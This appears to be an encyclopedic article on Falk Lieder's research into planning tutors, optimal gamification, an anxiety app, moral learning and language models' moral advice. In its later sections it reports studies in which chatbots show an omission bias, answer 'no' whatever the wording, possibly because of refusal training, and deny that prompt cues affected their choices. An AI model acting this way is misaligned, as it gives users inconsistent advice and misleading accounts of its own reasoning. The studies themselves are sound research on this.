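The road trip was the hardest test of transfer. Its search box looked nothing like the spider's web, and participants were under time pressure and had to keep costs down instead of collecting points. The cheapest hotel was always in a city with an airport, where the trip had to end, so it again helped to start from the end. Tutored learners did better than the group without feedback and better than another 253 people who had watched a video about making if–then plans. These effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the tutored learners' lead over the group with feedback on moves was not statistically significant. Tutored learners checked an airport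 hotel first on 46.3% of trials, although almost all of them had learned to plan backwards during training. Before the test, the researchers had also told participants that the spider game was a metaphor for life and asked how its lesson might apply to a road trip. Callaway and colleagues therefore regard the result as an upper limit on the transfer to expect in real life.

A sixth experiment, with 417 people, tested the two parts of the feedback separately and together. Learners who received both the delays and the advice scored 87.5, against 75.8 for those without feedback. Learners who received only the delays scored 77.7, and those who received only the advice scored 71.8. Neither score differed significantly from the score without feedback. The researchers call the delays especially important, but the scores are evidence only that the combination works.

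In another follow-up, people kept using the strategy in an environment where it was no longer especially useful, which showed that they had not learned when to use it. The researchers wrote that this problem should be solved before such tutors reach the public. A later paper from the same line of work, *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023), extended both the strategy discovery and the tutor to settings where part of the situation stays hidden, as it usually does in real problems.

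### Points against procrastination

People often procrastinate because the effort of a task comes now and the benefit comes later. Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues tried to move the benefit forward by using points, and calculated how many each action should earn. In a 2019 article, they called this method optimal gamification. It is a cognitive prosthesis, so it requires no lasting change in the person.

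The points for an action that takes a person from situation s to situation s′ are

f(s, s′) = γ·V*(s′) − V*(s).

V* is the most a person can expect to gain from a situation onwards, and γ is the probability that they can still collect later rewards. The points thus measure how much an action improves the person's prospects. V*(s) is the same for every option in a given situation, so adding the points to the immediate reward ranks the options by their long-term value. Even someone who considers only the next reward will then choose well.

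Suppose a writing job has two parts, each part takes effort worth 5, and finishing both entitles the writer to a payment worth 20. With no discounting (γ = 1), the writer's prospects are worth 10 at the start, 15 after the first part and 20 after the second. Watching videos gives 1 unit of pleasure, but the writer then misses the deadline, so the prospects fall to 0. The immediate reward is higher for videos (+1) than for writing (−5). Points equal to the change in prospects give the first part of the job 15 − 10 = 5 and the videos 0 − 10 = −10. Adding these points to the immediate rewards gives totals of 0 for writing and −9 for videos.

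Points of this form are also hard to exploit. With γ = 1, anyone who returns to the situation they started in has earned no net points. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved the general result for machine learning in 1999. Points never change which course of action is best if they equal the change in some measure of how good each situation is. The guarantee applies to the problem as the designer has described it, so if the designer is mistaken about what the person wants, the points will be wrong too.

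In the first experiment, 186 participants routed an aeroplane between six cities in a game adapted from one by Quentin Huys and colleagues, in which the best route begins with a loss. The median participant lost 18.75 per trial without points and gained 5 with the calculated points. Another group received a simpler incentive, a bonus for every move towards the most profitable city with no penalty for moving away. The bonus made a bad shortcut look attractive, and this group did no better than people without points. In a second experiment, with 316 people, stars worked about as well as changing the payoffs, but only when the number of stars combined the points with the immediate reward. People who had to add the two together themselves did not improve significantly.

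The team then tested the incentives on a to-do list. They offered 111 people $20 for completing five tedious writing assignments within ten days. Of those who saw the calculated incentives, 85.2% finished, compared with 56.1% of the two control groups combined. Giving every assignment the same number of points did not help. Almost all the benefit came from getting people to finish a first assignment, and nearly everyone who did so continued. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist at Birkbeck who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that the difference was "quite impressive". The groups had only about 28 people each, and half of those with calculated incentives saw them as dollar amounts instead of points.

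A fourth experiment gave people two projects of five assignments each, one worth $20 and the other $1. Only 11.1% of those with calculated points worked on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% of those without points and 41.9% of those whose points depended on the length of the task. The $20 project was completed by 42.2% of those with calculated points and 34.9% of those without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that calculated points help people prioritise, but it did not reproduce the large effect on completion. Participants with calculated points did not feel more manipulated or less free than the others.

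### When nobody knows the value of a goal

In the to-do list experiments, the researchers knew what each project was worth because they were paying for it. The group planned to build the method into a digital companion that helps people achieve their goals, according to *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, a project description from ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories. Such a companion would have to determine what each goal is worth to its user.

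*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version. Users named the most important thing they wanted to get done in their lives, which counted as 100%, and rated their other goals relative to it. They also divided goals into milestones and estimated the hours each would take. The software calculated points for the milestones and recommended the goal whose milestone earned the most points per hour. The study had 259 participants in three groups. One group received these recommendations, another received one of their own goals at random, and the third chose a goal without the software.

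Participants rated the goals recommended by the software as less useful and less interesting than both randomly selected goals and goals that people chose unaided. Median motivation to pursue the goal was 6.3 out of 10 for recommended goals, 6 for random goals and 8 for freely chosen ones. People planned to spend a median of 2 hours on the recommended goal in the following week, and 8 hours on one they had chosen. Those who received the calculated recommendations were also less willing to use the software again than those who received random ones.

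Lieder and colleagues traced the failure to the measure of points per hour, which led the software, working as instructed, to pick small, quick goals. Suppose a life's work is worth 100 points and takes 2,000 hours, while a minor errand is worth 1 point and takes one hour. The errand earns 20 times as much per hour. A scale from 1% to 100% makes this worse because nobody can use it to rate the life's work as ten thousand times as valuable as the errand.

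Participants' ratings do not prove that the goals were bad for them, since nobody checked what they later achieved. People may also prefer goals they picked themselves, and the group without software listed goals for the next week while the others had planned for a month. Neither that preference nor the different time frames explain why the calculated choice did worse than a random one. Better wording would not necessarily have helped. In a later experiment with 470 people, an LLM wrote goals that were far more specific, measurable and otherwise well formed than those people wrote for themselves, but these criteria do not measure whether anyone wants to pursue the goals.

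### Training in daily life

The main obstacle to using the tutor outside the laboratory is transfer. Callaway and colleagues suggested avoiding it by giving feedback on the real activity, and described an application that does this for concentration at the computer. Users state what they intend to work on. The software compares this with the websites and programs they open, and gives negative feedback when they leave the task and positive feedback when they return to it. No transfer is needed while the software is running, but only a test with the feedback switched off can show whether users have become better at concentrating.

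A trial of InsightApp included such a test. Victoria Amo developed this phone app as Lieder's doctoral student to help people cope with stress and anxiety. Users learn to question anxious thoughts, practise accepting the feeling during a short breathing exercise, and design a "little monster" that stands for their anxious habits. When they notice the habit during the day, they "catch" the monster and then choose how to act.

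In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, Amo and Lieder (2025) randomly assigned 228 adults to InsightApp or to a placebo version with attention and memory exercises. The training lasted a week, with daily reports for four days before and seven days after. The analysis covered the 197 people who met the participation rules. The two groups did not differ significantly on questionnaires about mental health and well-being, either directly after the training or a week later. The trial had only a 32% chance of detecting a small effect on these measures, so it cannot rule one out.

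The daily reports were more favourable. For each additional point of stress on a ten-point scale, anxiety rose by 9 points out of 100 in the placebo group and 7.64 in the InsightApp group, a 15% smaller increase. InsightApp users' struggle with their anxiety also rose 12% less. They reported acting on their values more, by about 7 points out of 100. But their average anxiety during the training week was not significantly lower, and the result for struggle was significant only because the test was one-sided. In the week after the training, the effects on anxiety and on acting on their values were no longer significant, but the effect on struggle remained, at 18%.

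The placebo is a strength of this trial, because many studies of such applications compare users with people who receive nothing and expect no benefit. But the analysis left out people who dropped out or did not follow the rules, so its results apply to people who keep using the application. All the outcomes were self-reported by paid volunteers from the general population. Amo and Lieder called the results mixed and recommended longer and larger trials, including one with patients.

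## Studies of moral decisions by people and language models

Lieder says his mission is to strengthen the science of fostering people's "motivation and capacity to make the world a better place". At UCLA he studies how people decide when their own interests conflict with other people's, and how experience changes those decisions. According to The Decision Lab's *Falk Lieder*, his research there aims for insights into rationality, altruism and morality that can improve society and the future of humanity. The Rational Altruism Lab offers student projects on moral learning, systematic moral reflection, moral advice from AI, and the heuristics people use when their interests conflict with those of others.

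### How outcomes change moral reasoning

Moral rules and cost–benefit reasoning, which weighs an act's good and bad consequences, can lead to opposite choices. For example, a doctor who has promised a patient secrecy may be able to protect someone else by breaking the promise. Doing so would violate the rule against breaking promises, even though the likely consequences may be better.

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2026), Maier, Cheung and Lieder reported that how much people rely on moral rules or on cost–benefit reasoning depends partly on how their earlier choices turned out. They regard this as metacognitive learning, which Lieder had already studied in planning. For example, someone whose lie to spare a friend's feelings ends badly might conclude only that they should not lie to this friend. They might also learn to trust rules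 more and their own calculations less, which would affect how they approach an unrelated dilemma, such as whether to report a colleague. Two people with the same values could develop different moral habits because their past choices happened to have different results.

As in planning, people can learn the wrong lesson from a lucky result. A defender of moral rules could also object that a good result does not make it right to break a promise. The finding helps explain why people reason differently about moral questions, but it does not show which kind of reasoning they should use.

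A choice alone also reveals little about the reasoning behind it, because a person may keep a promise out of principle or because they expect trouble from breaking it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder have therefore developed questionnaires in which people report how far they relied on rules, cost–benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation. Another project, listed in the Rational Altruism Lab's *Publications*, distinguishes two ways of learning from moral outcomes. In "model-free" learning, people repeat what has worked before. In "model-based" learning, they use what they know about how actions lead to outcomes, so they can change course without first experiencing a bad result. The Harvard psychologist Fiery Cushman is a co-author.

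### The exchange over contractualism

Cushman also worked with Levine, Chater and others on *Resource-rational contractualism*, which presents a theory of why people use both rules and cost–benefit reasoning. The theory starts from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests reach agreements that benefit everyone involved. Ideally, the people affected would negotiate each case, but this takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts. They can imagine how a negotiation would go instead of holding one, and they can adopt a general standard instead of settling each case separately. On this theory, weighing everyone's welfare and following rules are both shortcuts that approximate what rational bargainers would agree to.

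A worked example separates this ideal from maximising total benefit. Two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets x tokens, the total value is

x + 2(10 − x) = 20 − x,

which is highest when the second person gets everything. The first person would never agree to that. A standard solution to bargaining problems, named after the mathematician John Nash, instead maximises the product of the two gains:

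x · 2(10 − x).

This is highest at x = 5, which gives the first person $5 and the second $10. The total falls from $20 to $15, but both people benefit.

In the commentary *What is morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier accepted that moral thinking relies on efficient shortcuts but questioned whether the shortcuts approximate agreement. They wrote that other moral theories can be combined with resource-rationality in the same way. Their main example is global consequentialism, which judges everything, including acts, rules, motives and habits of thought, by its consequences. A moral rule would then be a good shortcut if following it does the most good overall, after allowing for the effort it saves. Keeping promises could pass this test even if it sometimes leads to a worse result.

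Expected choiceworthiness, their other alternative, is a way to decide when one is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory T rates an option a, and the person weights the ratings by how much they believe each theory:

EC(a) = Σ P(T) · C_T(a).

Suppose someone is 60% confident in a theory that rates breaking a promise at +10 compared with keeping it, and 40% confident in one that rates it at −20. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking the promise is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so they should keep it, even though they find the first theory more likely. Someone who decided this way would respond to both rules and consequences without treating either as an approximation of a bargain. Lieder and his co-authors suggested that including several moral objectives could explain more of everyday morality than contractualism alone.

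The best counterargument comes from the original article, where Levine and colleagues argue that splitting the tokens equally probably matches people's sense of fairness better than giving them all to one person. They also cite experiments in which people who divided resources came close to Nash's solution and considered the result fair. A global consequentialist could reply that a habit of splitting equally does more good in the long run because it prevents quarrels. But then both theories would predict the same behaviour, and the token example could no longer distinguish them.

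Beliefs about people who cannot bargain provide a better test. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people believe those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. This belief is easier to explain if morality is about everyone's welfare than if it is about mutual advantage. Expected choiceworthiness can also accommodate it, but a researcher who may choose both the theories and the confidence in each can fit almost any pattern of judgments. Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that limits on computing power do not fully determine which moral process a person uses. The consequentialist version could share the assumption that they do.

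### Concern for distant people

Two of the lab's projects concern what might make donors in rich countries care more about people in poor countries, who have almost no bargaining power over them. People in rich countries tend to underestimate how well off they are by world standards. In *Communicating Global Income Rank Increases Charitable Donations* (2025), Spiteri, Maier and colleagues found that telling people where their after-tax income ranks globally made them give more. Earlier research had found that people adjust their view of who ought to donate to suit their own income, so the team also tested whether asking people how much those at different income ranks should give could raise donations further.

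The message about rank corrects a factual mistake without requiring anyone to change their values, so it is harder to criticize as manipulative than many other appeals. But it also draws attention to global poverty, so higher donations alone do not show that the corrected belief caused the increase.

The other project, a collaboration between Spiteri and Lieder, is about how learning changes a person's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests the person takes into account. According to UCLA, Spiteri and Lieder expect the circle to grow when people learn how their own past decisions affected distant others, but only if they pay attention to those effects and empathise with the people concerned. For example, a shopper who sees the low price of a shirt but never hears about the factory can't learn from the purchase's effects there. Spiteri and Lieder had already reported in 2024 that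 selective attention can bias moral learning. With Maier, they have since proposed a mathematical account of how people learn moral weights, that is, how much another's welfare counts in their decisions, in *A computational theory of learning moral weights* (2026).

### Dilemmas put to four chatbots

Many people now ask chatbots for moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, June 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models' responses to moral dilemmas with the choices of people facing the same dilemmas. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would.

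The four main models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. They date from 2023 or 2024, and the results apply to that generation.

Study 1 compared language models with a representative sample of 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. In these, the models were more altruistic than the participants. The other 13 set cost–benefit reasoning against a moral rule, on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. In these, the models had a stronger omission bias than the participants, meaning a preference for inaction even when it leads to an equal or worse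 outcome than action. The models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot fully explain this bias.

Altruism and omission bias may be connected. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in questions about helping others about half the time, whether or not it required action. Language models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when they could carry on as before. On these figures, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action.

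Study 2, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas and found a second bias. Most of the models tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant. An example from 404 Media shows how this can reverse the advice. Someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model that answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help is advising the person to stay on the call. If it also answers "no" when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, it is now advising the person to help.

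The two biases can occur together, but researchers can separate them. Suppose, for example, that a model answers "no" 90% of the time when asked about leaving and 30% of the time when asked about staying. It then recommends staying 90% of the time under the first wording and 70% under the second. The 20-point difference comes from the wording alone. On average, the model recommends staying 80% of the time, but this might reflect a considered view that the call matters more. To test for omission bias, researchers also need a version in which helping is the default, for example because the person is already sitting with the roommate and the call has not started.

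In Study 3, 491 people and the models responded to everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" wordings, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. This replication matters because published dilemmas from psychology experiments may be in a model's training data, and because forum posts are closer to what users ask chatbots about. However, the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, had listed GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" bias.

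### Does fine-tuning cause the biases?

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular use. Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had strong omission and "no" biases. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, its results suggest that the biases come from training a model to be a chatbot and not from fine-tuning in general.

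Cheung, Maier and Lieder concluded that chatbot fine-tuning is the likely source. The evidence comes from one family of models, and any of several steps in chatbot training might be responsible. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could plausibly teach it to say "no" too often, but the comparison did not isolate that step.

### What persists in newer models

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of omission bias with 218 dilemmas. Each comes in two versions with opposite defaults. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend will end its suffering only if the driver says to. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless the driver objects. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second, so a model that answers "no" to both has favoured inaction regardless of the outcome. Lee and colleagues also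 counted double "yes" answers, which they call action bias. Their results for five models, including some from 2025 and 2026, were as follows.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

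Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat and GLM-4.6 still leaned towards inaction, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o contradicted themselves slightly more often in favour of action. But "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that answered "no" to everything would appear to have a total omission bias. The test therefore cannot show which of the two biases from the 2025 study has persisted. It also had no human participants or collective action problems, so it cannot show whether newer models are still more biased or more altruistic than people.

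The percentages also depend on the choice of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues selected cases in which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The five models averaged 16.6% double "no" answers on these cases, compared with 7.5% on a random sample from the wider pool. GPT-4o scored low even though it was one of the models with a strong omission bias in the 2025 study.

Lee and colleagues criticised that study for using only 13 paired dilemmas, a single kind of moral conflict and few models. Their count leaves out the Reddit dilemmas in Study 3, but the other two criticisms are fair. Lee and colleagues' own results also complicate the explanation based on fine-tuning, because chatbot training did not produce a fixed amount of bias. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave double "no" answers in 49.1% of cases,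 compared with 11.0% for the version with 70 billion.

Asking eight models to reason step by step reduced their double "no" answers from 30.0% to 14.0% on average. Double "yes" answers rose from 6.2% to 14.3%, so part of the reduction was a switch from one inconsistency to another. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised double "no" answers to 40.4%.

### Criticisms of dilemma tests

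Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's moral choices even when the dilemma stays the same. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and three other models which of two groups to save from death. They then added a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one of the groups. These cues changed the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, whereas repeating the original prompt changed them by 1.1. Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect, and in these cases the models usually recognised the cue but denied that it had affected their choice.

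Similarly, Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up. This criticism most weakens studies that infer a model's values from one wording. Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording, and according to Dolan the biases appeared with several prompting methods. Their conclusion that the advice is inconsistent is therefore better supported than any particular percentage.

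Testing for consistency also partly avoids an objection raised in *Beyond Verdicts*, where Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that researchers focus too much on whether models give the same verdicts as people. It does so because a model that contradicts itself about the roommate has made a mistake whatever the right answer is. But a perfectly consistent model could still reason badly or overlook what matters in a situation, and these tests would not detect that.

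Omission bias may not always be a fault. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that biases often help people decide, and that one way to choose which to keep in a model is to see how well they work in practice. A chatbot knows little about a user's life, and bad advice to act may be harder to undo than bad advice to wait, so some caution about action could be reasonable. The "no" bias has no such defence, because rewording a question changes neither the risks nor the choices.

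### Lieder's stated views on AI

In the 2025 paper, Lieder and his co-authors warn that uncritical reliance on language models could amplify human biases and introduce new ones. They also write that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Maier, a co-author, told PsyPost that users' ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers should also use tests from cognitive psychology. Cheung, another co-author, told 404 Media that people would probably not want to rely uncritically on a friend whose advice was inconsistent.

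Maier also pointed out that the study measured the advice, not its effect on people. The Rational Altruism Lab has since begun to investigate how advice from language models affects the way people resolve social dilemmas. It is also testing an online survey that uses Socratic questions to help people learn from the consequences of their past decisions, and plans to turn it into a chatbot.
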